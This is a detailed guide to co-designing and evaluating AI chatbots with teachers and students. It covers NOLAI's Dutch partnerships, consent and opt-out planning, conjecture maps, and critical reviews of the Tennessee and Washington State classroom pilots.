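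**A usage data review** takes place once people are using the tool. The team looks for an unexpected pattern, writes down its best guess at the reason, and returns to the schools to ask teachers. Tari's records showed teachers switching into Kinyarwanda, although they were supposed to teach in English. When staff visited, they found teachers privately practising their English pronunciation before students arrived. The developers added a translation feature, and 30% to 40% of conversations now include a translation request. EdTech Hub cautions that teachers may not realise anyone is looking at these data, so the team has to tell them beforehand.

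### NOLAI: schools, scientists and companies

The Netherlands has a standing arrangement for this kind of partnership. In projects run by the National Education Lab AI (NOLAI) at Radboud University, schools, scientists and companies develop AI prototypes as equal partners. NOLAI's *Hoe werkt co-creatie?* (2025) explains that the school supplies the problem and keeps checking whether the prototype solves it. The scientists contribute existing research findings and help develop and validate the prototype. The company builds the prototype or adapts one it already has. In return, the school gets specialist help and perhaps a working tool, the scientists get a real problem to study, and the company gets early contact with future users.

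NOLAI's *Three New Project Proposals Approved* describes a typical team, in which a school, a school board, researchers from Saxion and the University of Amsterdam, and the publisher Boom work together to help children prepare arguments for a class debate. The project runs for three years once a steering committee has approved the proposal.

- **Concept year.** According to NOLAI's *AI for education*, the partners begin with an ethical review, then work out the teaching idea and look at what is already on the market. Developers start building only if the concept wins approval.
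- **Development year.** Developers build, test and refine the prototype in short cycles, with teachers and researchers involved throughout.
- **Validation year.** Teachers and students try the prototype in class, and the partners check whether it answers the school's original question.

Some teachers give much more time than others. NOLAI's "Teachers in Residence", for example, spend every Thursday at the university. Schools also have participation councils, made up of staff, parents and/or students. These councils have formal rights to advise on or approve key school decisions, according to NOLAI's *Building a future proof edtech ecosystem* (2026). A team should therefore ask early whether its trial counts as such a decision.

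NOLAI's first project set out in 2023 to combine the data from schools' different mathematics programs into one dashboard, which was what schools had requested most. According to NOLAI's *mAIchart PO and the importance of companies in co-creation*, the schools and researchers began without a company, expecting to bring in developers once the concept phase was under way. Finding developers took longer than planned, and NOLAI stopped the project so that it could start again with all three partners.

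It is too soon to judge the model by its results. NOLAI expected its first projects to finish from September 2026, and its page *Learning to read technically with ASR* still lists that reading project, which began in January 2023, as running. The most advanced work is a follow-on pilot of Snappet Copilot, which suggests arithmetic lesson plans that teachers can accept, change or ignore. NOLAI's *From co-creation to co-implementation* says the pilot began in four schools, with 20 more to follow, and that teachers, developers and researchers meet every six weeks to improve the tool and how they use it.

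The results reported so far are testimonials. In NOLAI's *State secretary Becking visits AI pilot at school*, teachers say they understand their students' progress better, and a student says she did 120 problems instead of her usual 40. She may have learned more, or the problems may have been easier. NOLAI's project pages include no test scores, so they are a useful guide to organising a partnership but do not yet show that the resulting tools help students learn. Molenaar, who is NOLAI's scientific director, and Sleegers proposed measuring this at the validation stage in a chapter for the OECD, with randomised trials as one option.

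### What teachers look for in an AI tool

At the mathematics summit, Demszky and colleagues asked teachers to write their own rubrics for judging AI tools. On the first day participants discussed their values, heard a short introduction to language models and tried ChatGPT in small groups on a teaching task of their choice. On the second day they had ten minutes to draft a rubric, with a description of good and bad performance on each criterion, and then revised it after talking to a partner. The researchers sorted 211 criteria from 55 teachers into 18 types, some of which appear here:

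| What the teacher looked for | Teachers who included it (of 55) |
|---|---|
| Sources, reasons and honesty about uncertainty | 27 |
| Accuracy | 26 |
| Accessibility for different learners | 26 |
| Awareness of the class and curriculum | 23 |
| Less time and effort | 20 |
| Students still do the hard thinking | 20 |
| Control for the teacher | 8 |
| Advice that improves the teacher's own practice | 6 |
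| Privacy | 1 |

Demszky and colleagues suspect privacy rarely came up because teachers assumed their districts had dealt with it. They also call the criteria first attempts, since some participants found the exercise rushed. Their results come from mathematics teachers who had just used a general chatbot, and a different exercise might have produced a different list.

In *Teacher Perspectives on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), 13 teachers gave feedback on a proposed AI tool for their classrooms. At first they saw personalised feedback as a main benefit, but data privacy became one of their main concerns when the researchers presented specific uses, such as analysing students' reports of their own emotions. In later online sessions, 16 teachers came up with ideas from detailed classroom scenarios, and ranked class-wide data analysis and personalised feedback above creating content and automating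 administrative work.

The groups were small and the later sessions used a different activity, so the change among the 13 is the more convincing result. What teachers say they want from AI in general will probably change when a team shows them a mock-up of an upcoming lesson, including what the tool would store about each student.

### Consent, data and an equal activity for those who opt out

Demszky and colleagues separated attendance at the summit from consent to the research, so teachers could attend without joining the study. All 61 agreed to take part. Students need this separation even more, because they did not apply to be there.

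The team should ask separately for permission to let a child use the chatbot, to read the chats and to record an interview, because a family may agree to some of these and refuse others. It will normally need both a parent's permission and the child's agreement, though the details depend on local law and the ethics board. The form should explain in plain words what data the tool stores, who can read it, whether the company may train models on it and when the team will delete it. Students should also know whether their teacher will see the chats, since that may change what they type.

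The team can best protect students' privacy by not collecting personal data. Students can log in with a number instead of a name, but some will still type names into the chat, and someone has to remove them before the researchers share anything. Privacy rules may also limit what the tool can do. Sparks reports that staff in the Californian programme could give their behaviour app the school's policies but not students' personal data, so it was less able to detect patterns.

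A student who uses the chatbot but declines the research can do the same lesson, and the team leaves their chats and scores out of its analysis. A student who declines the chatbot needs another activity with the same learning goal, the same amount of time and comparable help. For the equations lesson, that could be the same worksheet with printed hint cards and a classmate or teacher to ask. The team should prepare this activity before it sends out the forms, and neither choice should affect a student's grade.

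The team has to report how many students opted out. If 8 families in a class of 30 decline to take part, the results describe only 22 students. The other 8 students would make a poor comparison group, even if their families later let the team use their test scores, because families who decline may differ from the rest in ways that affect learning.

### How recruitment goes wrong

Teachers who volunteer tend to be enthusiasts, even when researchers try to recruit others. Demszky and colleagues deliberately sought sceptics, yet 74% of participants rated their scepticism at 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, and only three chose 4. The researchers think their group probably included too many people who were already curious about AI. In a school, a sign of this problem is that nobody in a planning meeting can think of a reason not to use the tool. The remedy is to invite everyone who teaches the topic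 and ask those who decline why. The Snappet pilot invites teachers who already know Snappet and gives a company address for signing up. That is practical for improving the product, but researchers will learn little about how newcomers cope.

Some busy teachers drop out, and others never really start. Everyone attending the summit had a chance to help plan it, but only 20 responded and 13 joined the interactive design sessions. Warning signs include the same two people answering every message and the others' lesson notes getting shorter. The team should cut the workload before it sends reminders. It should also include the teachers who leave in its account of the trial, because their reasons can reveal faults in the design, such as a chatbot that takes half the lesson to set up.

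When a company sets the agenda, the research question tends to match a feature the company is about to sell, and the research team may be unable to see the chats or change the tool's instructions. The company also has a stake in the evaluation's outcome. NOLAI responds by starting with a school's problem and choosing the company afterwards. It says it never starts from a technological solution, however good the idea. A smaller team can at least get a written agreement before the first lesson that gives it access to the chats and the right to publish.

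Teams can easily leave students out because adults can speak for them. If everything in the team's notes about what students want came from teachers, the team has not asked the students. Five short conversations after a lesson would help, including one with a student who avoided the chatbot. Molenaar and Sleegers discuss a model of innovation that includes students and families as well as teachers. Tallinn University coordinates an Estonian programme in which companies regularly meet schools and involve learners in development.

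Teachers may also want the tool to save them time, even when the study is about learning. EdTech Hub cites a trial in England in which science teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent about 31% less time on planning. It also cites a study suggesting that students can do worse when teachers use AI to make their materials. A tool could have both effects, and a team that measured only minutes saved and teacher satisfaction would miss the harm. The team should ask teachers what they will do with the extra time, then check whether they do it and whether students benefit. Many teachers would welcome the question. The more than 800 teachers EdTech Hub surveyed in 29 countries wanted AI to help them teach better as well as save them time.

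### Does co-design make better tools?

EdTech Hub argues for designing AI tools with teachers and offers South Korea as a warning. The country put $70 million into AI textbooks meant for every school by 2025, but fewer than 30% of schools adopted them. In a survey, 87.4% of teachers felt unprepared to use AI. This is weak evidence about co-design, because a national programme can fail for lack of training even if its developers worked well with teachers.

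EdTech Hub's own projects had encouraging results. Lesson Genie spread by word of mouth from 17 teachers to 200, faster than an earlier product that Taleemabad had introduced in a more top-down way. Teachers rated it 3.8 out of 5 overall and 4.2 for the multi-grade features, which they had influenced most. When Rwandan teachers found Tari's American accent hard to relate to, developers recorded a local teacher's voice, and use of the tool rose. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of co-design. Lesson Genie ran on an app that teachers already had, the teachers who rated the multi-grade features may have been those who needed them most, and nobody built a version without teachers for comparison. The reported results cover use, ratings and confidence, but not student learning.

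The projects provide good evidence that contact with teachers corrects developers' mistakes. Taleemabad would have designed for the wrong kind of classroom if its staff had stayed in the office. But the staff learned this by watching and helping teachers, which makes the teachers subjects on EdTech Hub's scale. The discovery about pronunciation practice came from usage records and school visits. Neither case shows that giving teachers more power over decisions would produce a better tool than listening to them carefully. There are other reasons to share that power, since teachers have to work with the result, but a team should not claim that sharing it has been shown to raise scores.

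A team could test part of the claim with little extra work. The researcher would write the chatbot's instructions alone and save them before first meeting with the teachers. After the teachers had revised the instructions, the team would randomly assign students to use either the original or the revised version for a few lessons, then compare what the two groups can do without the chatbot.

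## Writing down in advance how the tool is supposed to help

Before the first lesson, the teachers and the researcher should agree in writing on how they expect the tool to help. Otherwise, if test scores are disappointing, they will know only that something went wrong, and if scores are good, they can attribute them to whichever feature they prefer. The usual format is a conjecture map, which Sandoval proposed in *Conjecture Mapping* (2014) because researchers had written a lot about what educational design research is but little about how to do it. Critics also doubted that one study could judge a design and test a theory at the same time. A conjecture map separates the design from the theory on paper, so a team can test one before the other.

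### The parts of a conjecture map

A conjecture map reads from left to right, starting with an overall conjecture about what helps people learn. For the class working on equations with a chatbot, the conjecture might be that students learn more from a hint once they have committed to a step of their own, but this is too general for a designer to know what to build.

The next part of the map lists the design features that put the idea into practice. Sandoval names four kinds: tools and materials, the structure of the task, the roles people take, and the ways of talking that the design should encourage. In the equations class, the list would include the chatbot, the worksheet, and perhaps a rule that students work alone for the first ten minutes. A team building an AI tool can easily leave out everything but the tool. The map omits features that nobody expects to affect learning, such as the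 chatbot's name.

The features should lead to mediating processes, which are the things students or teachers must be seen doing for the tool to have its intended effect. Sandoval compares them to the lift an aeroplane must generate before it can fly. Researchers can look for these processes in what people do and say, or in what they produce along the way. With a chatbot, much of the first kind of evidence comes from the interaction record, and the second comes from students' written work.

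The outcomes are on the far right. They should be specific enough that the team knows how to measure them, such as "solves ten equations of this type without the chatbot a week later" rather than "better at algebra."

People often mistake a feature for a process. *Scout* (2026), which describes a game about the energy and water that AI-assisted programming uses, provides an example. Displaying a history of the player's sessions is a feature, comparing past attempts is a process, and being able to interpret an unfamiliar workflow is an outcome. Players may see the history without comparing their attempts, so displaying it is not evidence that they did.

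### Two kinds of link, and what to record for each

Sandoval calls a link from features to a process a *design conjecture*: if students do this task with this tool, they will behave in this way. A link from a process to an outcome is a *theoretical conjecture*: if students behave in this way, they will learn this. To test a design conjecture, the researcher has to watch what happens in the lesson. Testing a theoretical conjecture also requires a measure of learning and a way to connect each student's score to what that student did.

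For the equations class, the team could write out the links like this, with a first row to check whether the features were used at all.

| Link | What the team expects | What it records | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to classroom | The chatbot asks for a first step before it helps, and the teacher hands out the new worksheet | Interaction record; a short lesson note | The chatbot gives hints without asking, or the class uses the old worksheet |
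| Feature to process | Students type a step of their own before the first hint | Students' messages up to the first hint | Fewer than half do so |
| Feature to process | Students explain the mistake in the worked solution in their own words | Worksheets; notes from two pairs the researcher sits beside | Most explanations repeat the chatbot's wording |
| Process to outcome | Students who do both can later solve similar equations alone | Ten equations without the chatbot, before the lessons and a week after | Most students do both and scores stay where they were |

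"Fewer than half" is an arbitrary threshold, but the team chose it before anyone had a result to defend. To check the last row, the team also needs each student to use one code number in both the chat and the test. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the students who wrote their own steps were the ones who improved.

The table deliberately leaves out most of what could happen in the lesson, because a map with thirty arrows would not help the researcher decide what to record. In Sandoval's own example, his team named only two kinds of interaction as the ones that mattered most.

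### Failure of enactment, of design and of theory

If test scores have not improved by the end of the equations lessons, there could be three different causes. *Program theory* makes the same distinction using an imaginary policy of giving people apples to improve their health. If the policy fails, the apples may never have arrived, people may not have eaten them, or people may have eaten them without their vitamin C levels rising.

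If the teacher ran out of time and let students use the chatbot without the new worksheet, the failure was one of enactment. The team has learned little about its design and should try again, perhaps with a shorter activity. If the chatbot asked for a first step and students typed "idk" until it stopped asking, the design failed, because the feature was there but did not produce the intended process. The team should change the feature. If students wrote thoughtful first steps for three weeks and still could not solve an equation alone, the problem is in the theory, and rewriting the chatbot's instructions would be wasted effort.

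It is hard to tell a fault in enactment from a fault in the design, and a team that likes its tool will be tempted to blame enactment every time. One teacher skipping the worksheet is an accident, but if three teachers skip it, the worksheet probably doesn't fit into a lesson, which is a fault in the design.

Sandoval's example shows that checking the first links before measuring learning can be useful. His team wanted primary-school children to argue scientifically. It expected that group experiments, together with lessons on how we know what we know, would lead children to back up their explanations with data and demand justification from each other. The team had no good measure of skill in arguing at first, so it recorded classroom talk. The same activities went differently in two teachers' classes, and the arguments were more productive where the teacher steered discussion towards consensus.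 The team then added ways of talking to its map as a design feature. Because two classrooms differ in many ways, the comparison gave the team a reason to revise the design but was weak evidence that consensus-building caused the more productive arguments.

Sandoval also warns against reading the arrows as separate causes with separate effects. The worksheet and the chatbot may work only in combination. Checking a map link by link therefore helps a team find where the design failed, but it does not show how much each feature contributed.

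### The Tennessee map

In *Fluency Without Evidence*, Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a conjecture map in graduate research methods courses at the University of Tennessee. The map grew out of the undergraduate course that Zahra and colleagues studied in spring 2025. The 14 students in that course wrote 442 prompts and most often used ChatGPT as a validator, pasting in a draft and asking whether it was right. ChatGPT made this easier by ending many replies with questions like "Does that make sense?", and students said yes and moved on. During the semester, the instructors started rehearsing in class how to work on each assignment before students began it. They also reminded students more often that their own reasoning counted for more than the model's output.

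The graduate courses used no new software. Students pasted a prompt into an AI chatbot, along with a problem from their instructor, such as whether a significant effect in observational data can be interpreted as causal. Zahra and colleagues describe their map in prose. As a table it looks like this:

| Part of the map | In the Tennessee courses |
|---|---|
| Overall conjecture | Students who treat the AI as a co-thinker reason better, and gain more, than those who use it to check or produce answers |
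| Design features | Students state and justify a position before the AI responds |
| | The AI replies only with questions |
| | The AI appears as a statistical system and not as an authority |
| Mediating process | Students stop looking for confirmation and weigh the AI's claims against evidence |
| Outcomes | Higher-order thinking (critical thinking and awareness of one's own thinking) and AI literacy |
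| What would count against it | All students treat the AI in the same way, or they differ in ways unrelated to their gains |

The last row is the most valuable. Few studies of AI tools state beforehand what result would embarrass them.

### What the courses returned

Four courses used the design in spring 2026. Two departed from the data collection plan and returned neither matched surveys nor interaction records. That left a doctoral course in quantitative methods for hospitality and tourism (Course A) and a course in educational data science (Course B), with 26 students enrolled, 20 of whom consented to the research. If the courses that followed the data collection plan also ran the activity more carefully, the results overstate how well the design works.

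| Measure | Students | Before | After | dz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy, self-rated (0–340) | 18 | 204.0 | 228.7 | 0.94 |
| Critical thinking, self-rated (13–65) | 19 | 55.2 | 57.1 | 0.35 |
| Awareness of own thinking, self-rated (19–95) | 19 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 0.05 |
| Three knowledge questions (correct answers out of 33, Course B only) | 11 | 27 | 31 | – |

The effect size here, dz, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The AI literacy gain of 24.72 points (95% confidence interval 11.58 to 37.86) is large by this measure. It averages about 0.7 of a point on each of 34 questions, which students answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Dividing the gain by the spread of the scores themselves, about 41 points, would give an effect size of 0.6. Comparing effect sizes across studies therefore requires checking which version each study reports.

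After correction for the number of tests, scores rose by a statistically significant amount on only one of the nine parts of the AI literacy scale, understanding AI. Changes in critical thinking, awareness of one's own thinking and scores on the knowledge questions were not statistically significant.

The students also submitted 104 transcripts of their chats. Nine had no retrievable content, mostly because the student had submitted a private link. Another 20, all from Course B, did not mark who was speaking, and several of those contained only the AI's side. These 29 transcripts were about 28% of the submissions. Zahra and colleagues suggest that some students saw the chat as a product to hand in, though unclear export instructions could have caused the same problems. The remaining 75 transcripts came from 16 students and contained 529 student messages, not counting the pasted prompts. Because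 77% of those messages came from Course A, they provide much less evidence about Course B.

### Link by link

Students had to state a position at the start of a conversation, and 25.5% of all their messages contained a phrase such as "I think" or "my reasoning". Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that this figure understates compliance, because later messages didn't have to state a position. Yet they also use it to argue that asking for a position was not enough and that the system should enforce it.

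The figure cannot support that argument. If a student had stated a position once in each of the 75 conversations, the share would have been 75 out of 529 messages, or 14%. A quarter of messages could therefore mean that every student complied, or equally that a few students said "I think" constantly while others never did. The redesigned assignments also asked students to commit to an answer before they opened the chat, so some positions may never have appeared in it. The study does not report the share of conversations in which the student had a position before the AI's first reply, which would be the useful number.

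There are other signs that students did not follow the sequence consistently, though the extent is unknown. The researchers removed 65 pasted prompts from the 75 transcripts, which suggests that around ten conversations began without one. When the AI did not ask for a response, this was usually because the student had not started with the prompt.

**Asking only questions.** The AI directly asked for a response in 448 turns, so this feature was largely present. It is less clear that the AI asked *only* questions, because its median reply was 338 words and a question rarely needs that many. Students usually answered, though they ignored roughly a quarter of its questions. About half of their answers also did something else, such as asking a related question, revising a claim or challenging the AI.

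When students ignored the AI's questions, it was often because they were working through another list of questions. In Course A, several students typed in identical questions that had nothing to do with what the AI had just asked and had apparently come from the instructor. The instructor would mark their work, so they sensibly gave those questions priority. One student told the AI that its questions were "never ending" before moving on to the next item. This link failed in enactment at least partly because instructors had adapted the assignments in a way that competed with the dialogue.

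When students did engage in the dialogue, it sometimes worked as intended. One student described a question from the AI as "making me uncomfortable in a useful way", noticed an urge to keep adding variables until one gave a result, and concluded that the proposed explanation was doubtful. Zahra and colleagues found such passages by searching for explicit statements and offer them as illustrations. The passages show that the process can happen, but not how often it did.

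**Presenting the AI as a statistical system.** Students' rating of their own understanding of AI rose by a total of 5.72 points over six questions, or nearly a point on each. The designers hoped for this result, and it is the best support that any part of the map received. It is still weak evidence, because the study had no comparison group and students who spend a semester using a chatbot might rate their understanding higher whatever anyone tells them about it. The general prompt template in the paper's appendix does not tell the AI to describe itself as a statistical system, so it is hard to know how often students encountered this feature. According to the map, the feature also helps by first changing how students treat the AI, but the survey did not measure that change.

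The researchers did not test the central link, from co-thinking to better reasoning. They had a scheme for coding each message as validator, co-thinker or generator, but they report no counts for these codes. They therefore could not check whether students who treated the AI as a co-thinker gained more than the others, which was the test they had set themselves. Sandoval suggests asking of any design study, among other questions, whether it has a method for connecting measured outcomes to observed processes. This study does not connect the survey scores to the chats.

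### Did self-ratings rise while performance stayed flat?

Zahra and colleagues write that every self-report measure changed and no performance measure did. If so, the students had become more confident but not more capable.

Only the first half is right. According to the paper's methods section, the scales for critical thinking and for awareness of one's own thinking were also self-reports, so some self-ratings rose and others barely moved. The only measures of performance were the three knowledge questions, answered by 11 students. Everyone got one of these right at the start, so that score could not rise. Across all three, correct answers went from 27 to 31 out of 33, a gain of four out of a possible six. "Flat" is an odd word for that gain, though numbers this small prove nothing either way.

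A more ordinary explanation, that students rated themselves higher on what they had practised all semester, fits the data at least as well. In Course B the reliable gains were in skills such as making graphs with code and evaluating code that an AI had written. Ratings of general habits of mind, which no single course is likely to shift much, stayed about the same. Zahra and colleagues consider this explanation and prefer their own, but the survey can't show which is right.

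The undergraduate course is a better example of the contrast between self-ratings and performance. Its students took the Watson-Glaser test, a standard critical thinking test with right and wrong answers. Their average percentile went from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments and went from 33 to 37 for recognising assumptions. None of these results differs reliably from no change. Zahra and colleagues found that the students' self-ratings rose on all ten questions about statistics and the use of AI, and on most parts of the AI literacy scale. With 14 students and no comparison group, this is only a hint that self-ratings can rise without a matching improvement in performance.

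### Why the flat results say so little

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With 19 students, the Tennessee study had at least 80% power only for effects with a dz of 0.67 or more, which on the critical thinking scale means an average gain of about 3.7 points or more. Students had started at 55 out of a possible 65, so even a 3.7-point gain would have been more than a third of the improvement the scale allowed.

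The researchers measured a gain of 1.95 points, with a confidence interval from −0.70 to 4.59. That range includes a slight decline, no change and a worthwhile improvement. If the true effect were as large as the observed one (dz 0.35), a study of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time, even before any correction for testing many scales. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 66 students. The 13 critical thinking questions also had poor internal consistency at the start of the semester (a reliability of 0.64, where 1 is perfect), which adds noise to any change in the scores.

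Zahra and colleagues call these results uninformative about small or moderate change, but write in their abstract that critical thinking, awareness and knowledge "did not change". A team that reads only the abstract might drop a design that works. It would also be wrong to keep the design just because nobody has shown that it fails. With a single class, a team will often learn more by checking whether the mediating process occurs, because it can look for it in dozens of conversations.

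### What the team changed for the next cycle

Zahra and colleagues propose three changes to the tool. It should require students to enter some reasoning before continuing, save the conversations itself, and be designed for longer exchanges in which students respond to more of what the AI asks. Half of the conversations had five student messages or fewer.

A second phase with two instructors is under way. Instructors now get explicit guidance instead of adapting the prompt as they see fit, and the assignments include a step where students state a position. Students must complete the surveys as part of the course, and the researchers measure learning with objectively scored work.

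The guidance and the revised assignments address the clearest fault in the record, the lists of questions that competed with the dialogue. Zahra and colleagues had already concluded from the undergraduate course that a prompt must be tailored to the course and assignment before the semester starts, and that giving students a general prompt to adapt does not work. The graduate students still had to paste in and adapt a template. Other lessons from the undergraduate course were to build reflection into most assignments, give marks for the quality of students' questions to the AI, and hold weekly meetings where instructors compare observations.

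Longer conversations are a riskier target, because a student may stop after three messages when the problem is solved, and one who has to keep going may pad the conversation. The requirement to enter reasoning could fail in the same way if "I think the answer is yes" is enough to unlock the AI. It would help if the team's next map described what a real position looks like and gave examples of entries that do not count. Since several things are changing together, the team will not be able to tell which change produced a better result in the next cycle.

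### When the map changes after the results

A team can always redraw a conjecture map to fit its results. If students ignore the chatbot's questions and their scores rise anyway, the team can add an arrow from "reads the chatbot's explanation" to "solves equations", and the published map will match every result. Forbidding changes isn't a solution, because Sandoval wants teams to revise their maps as they learn.

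The remedy is for the team to save a dated copy of the map before the first lesson, along with the results that would count against each link. The copy should be somewhere the team cannot quietly edit it, such as a public research registry. Whenever the team changes the map, it saves a new dated version and notes what prompted the change. If the team adds an arrow because of something it saw in October, that arrow is a prediction about the class in March, and October's data cannot confirm it. Zahra and colleagues did part of this. They drew their conjecture from one group of students and tried it on another, and they fixed and dated their coding scheme before they began coding, but they do not report a date for the map.

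Publishing both versions of the map takes little work. *Empowering Educators in AI*, by Hutchins, Zhang and colleagues, prints the map for an AI course for teachers before and after three one-hour design sessions with six educators, with the changes in green. The changes show that the educators wanted shorter activities and materials they could take straight into class, and that they added an outcome about forming an unbiased opinion of AI. The educators asked for these changes before the course ran, so the changes are not yet evidence that the revised design works.

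Keeping an honest sequence of maps can also expose a gap in the team's thinking. Deister, Garzetti and Schlauch (2022), in *Conjecture Maps in der Praxis*, describe three school projects. One, on inclusive mathematics teaching, had defined inclusion as participation and learning, but drawing the map made it obvious that nobody had said how to recognise learning in mathematics. Deister and colleagues recommend that researchers work from a map with specific processes and give readers a simpler summary. That is sensible as long as the detailed map is available too, because a summary can easily leave out the links that failed.

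Some researchers draw the conjecture map only after the design has been used, and say so. For *Same Activity, Divergent Impacts* (2026), researchers built a separate map for each participant in a physics activity from that person's own account, with no prior expectation about how anyone would engage. *Conjecture mapping to optimize the educational design research process* describes similar retrospective mapping of an online orientation resource for university students. Such maps are a good source of ideas for the next design, but the events they were drawn from could not have contradicted them.

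Dating the map does not help if its entries are vague. An entry such as "Students engage critically with the AI" fits almost any lesson. Before saving the map, the team can show it to a colleague outside the project and ask them to describe a lesson that would prove it wrong. If the colleague can't, the map needs another draft.

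## Running a classroom cycle, recording it and revising the tool

Once the team has saved its map, it can give students the tool. For the equations class, a cycle might take two weeks. It would start with a small try-out, followed by the first lessons, a weekly review with the teachers, and a decision on each proposed change.

Two accounts of a 2025 pilot in Washington State show in unusual detail what such work involves. They are a report by Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), *AI as a Teaching Partner*, and Liu's dissertation (2026), *AI-Powered K-12 Instruction*, which analyses the pilot's chats.

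### From the try-out to the weekly review

The try-out needs only three or four students and half an hour, on the devices and network the class will use. The team has already tested the chatbot's mathematics at a desk, so the researcher is looking for anything that would waste a lesson, such as a login that fails or a reply that takes twenty seconds. Leanlab Education's *Humans in the Loop* (2024) describes co-design studies with five companies and more than 40 American teachers, in which classes repeatedly lost time to slow loading. The chatbot may work for four students and still stall with thirty, so the teacher should bring the printed hint cards to the first lesson.

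At the start of that lesson, students need to hear what the chatbot is for, what they should produce, and when to stop. Liu describes a routine that the Washington researchers recommended, in which the teacher gives shared instructions, walks around while students work, and then has them compare their work in a group or class discussion. The team should not change the chatbot during the lesson unless it does something unsafe. If the researcher rewrites the chatbot's instructions partway through, the chats will come from two different versions, and the team may not remember later which chats came from which version.

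The researcher can read the chats later, so time in the room is better spent watching what the chats leave out. It helps to choose four or five students before the lesson, so that the liveliest table does not get all the attention, and to note every few minutes what each has on screen and on paper. In Washington, some students who could not get an answer out of the tool pasted in one from ChatGPT, which could look like good work in the interaction record. Others stalled when the AI asked several questions at once, and joined in after their teacher told them to pick one. Without a note of what the teacher said, and when, the researcher would wrongly credit the AI for their joining in.

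The weekly review takes about 45 minutes. The teachers speak first, so that the data doesn't affect how they remember the lesson. The researcher then presents a count for each link in the map and ten chats, drawn at random so that the discussion doesn't centre on the funniest ones. Liu's interview guide has questions worth borrowing, such as what teachers changed between their first and later attempts and why, and whether the tool ever seemed to interfere with their relationship with their students.

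The team then goes through the proposed changes one by one. For each, it asks which link in the map the change should repair and what it expects to see if the repair works. The equations team's record of one meeting might look like this:

| Date | What the team saw | Proposed change | Decision | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 12 of 22 students typed "idk" until they got a hint | Give a hint only after a line of algebra, right or wrong | Make it, as version 3 | No more than 4 students get a hint without an attempt |
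| 6 October | Two students wanted a friendlier chatbot | Add encouragement to each reply | Reject, because replies are already too long | – |
| 6 October | One pair found the planted mistake at once | Plant a harder mistake | Wait and read all the worksheets | Decide on 13 October |

The record should include rejected proposals because someone is likely to suggest them again later. Changing the chatbot and the worksheet in the same week makes it harder to tell which one caused an improvement, but a team with six lessons that tests one change at a time can test at most five changes after the first lesson.

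### What to store

| What to store | What the team cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| The model's name, exact version and settings | Whether new behaviour came from the team's revision or from the supplier |
| Every version of the system instructions, with dates | Which chats came from which design |
| The documents the software retrieved for each reply | Whether a wrong answer came from the model or from last year's worksheet |
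| Full exchanges, both sides, with times and student code numbers | Whether a student tried a step before the hint or after it |
| The task set, exactly as students received it | Whether the chatbot or the worksheet asked for an explanation |
| What the teacher said and did, with times | Whether the AI or the teacher got a student moving again |

The software should save chats automatically, since the Tennessee team lost more than a quarter of its transcripts by relying on students to submit them. Automatic records can still have gaps. In the Washington pilot, 30 conversations lost their link to the teacher's instructions because the teacher had deleted the activity, and its description with it. Archiving old activities would have prevented this. The dissertation identifies the model behind the tool only as "e.g., GPT-4o", so readers can't be sure which model the students used.

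Teams should also record what they count as an activity or a classroom. The pilot report lists 18 teachers, who created 114 AI conversations for 21 classrooms and up to 600 students. The dissertation lists 16 teachers, who ran 77 activities in 39 classrooms with 878 students. Different counting rules may explain part of the gap, and the dissertation also covers a longer period, about ten weeks.

### Seven weeks with Colleague AI

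Colleague AI is an education platform whose classroom version has four main features. The Teaching Aide chats with each student, following instructions the teacher writes. The assessment tool drafts rubrics, then comments on students' work and scores it. The AI Tutor helps with whatever students ask, and Student Growth Insights summarises students' chats and common questions for the teacher.

The researchers recruited 25 teachers from four public school districts and one independent school. Four withdrew at the start because they lacked time, leaving 21. More than 600 students in grades 6 to 12 used the platform, in subjects including algebra, Spanish and marine biology. Teachers prepared every activity in two versions, one with AI and one without, so that students could opt out.

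| Week | What teachers did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Set up class lists and consent, and explored a demonstration version |
| 2 | Learned about the Teaching Aide and designed two conversations |
| 3 | Learned about rubrics and AI grading, and refined their Teaching Aide instructions |
| 4 | Ran a first Teaching Aide lesson, wrote a reflection and met as a group |
| 5 | Ran two assessments, with a group meeting in between |
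| 6 | Checked the Student Growth Insights summaries and adjusted their teaching |
| 7 | Completed a final survey and compared lessons learned |

The AI Tutor had no week of its own and no formal evaluation.

The researchers asked teachers for 5 to 10 hours a week, or 35 to 70 hours each over the pilot. That is at least three times what the equations team plans to ask. The teachers were paid by the hour, but they gave less feedback as the pilot went on. Only 13 of the 19 teachers who used the assessment tool returned forms about it, and several of the others blamed the end of the school year. In the final survey, teachers gave an average of 8 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the platform, but only 14 of the 21 answered. Introducing the features one at a time made each one easier to learn, but it meant that teachers tried the grading feature when everyone was busiest.

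### What went wrong in the lessons

When teachers did not set a clear task, students and the AI talked aimlessly. About 28% of teachers reported that most students took part thoughtfully, while 66% saw mixed engagement. Participation improved when the conversation led to something students had to hand in, such as a short reflection at the end of the lesson.

The chats suggest that students mostly stayed on topic but did not always think as hard as the teacher wanted. For the dissertation, a model coded the conversations, and a researcher who checked 50 of them agreed with 87% of the most important codes. The model rated 71% of conversations as fully on track and fewer than 1% as substantially off track. It also rated each conversation on the four-level Depth of Knowledge scale, which runs from recalling facts (1) to extended work across several sources (4). In 38% of conversations, students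 never reached the level their teacher had aimed for.

Some of that shortfall comes from how it was measured. A student cannot fall short when the teacher aims for level 1, but 46% did when the teacher aimed for level 3. The coding also missed any reasoning that students did on paper or aloud.

Instructions with a clear stopping point, such as "stop after two points backed by evidence", were associated with a shortfall 0.22 levels smaller, a sizeable difference given that the average shortfall was 0.39. But teachers who write such instructions may also plan better lessons, and the reported analysis does not adjust for differences between teachers. Five of the 16 teachers produced two-thirds of the conversations, so the result may mostly reflect a few people's habits. Still, adding a stopping point takes one sentence, so a team can reasonably add one now and check the effect in its own class.

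Students, especially younger ones, lost interest when the AI wrote long replies that ended with several questions. High school students coped better with long exchanges. Teachers asked for shorter replies by default and a way to switch the AI between coaching and explaining.

The AI struggled with geometric figures, tables and graphs, which made it less useful in mathematics and earth science. Conversations in which students explained a method or looked for an error went better. Models have improved greatly at reading images since spring 2025, so teams should test the tool on their own diagrams to see whether the problem remains.

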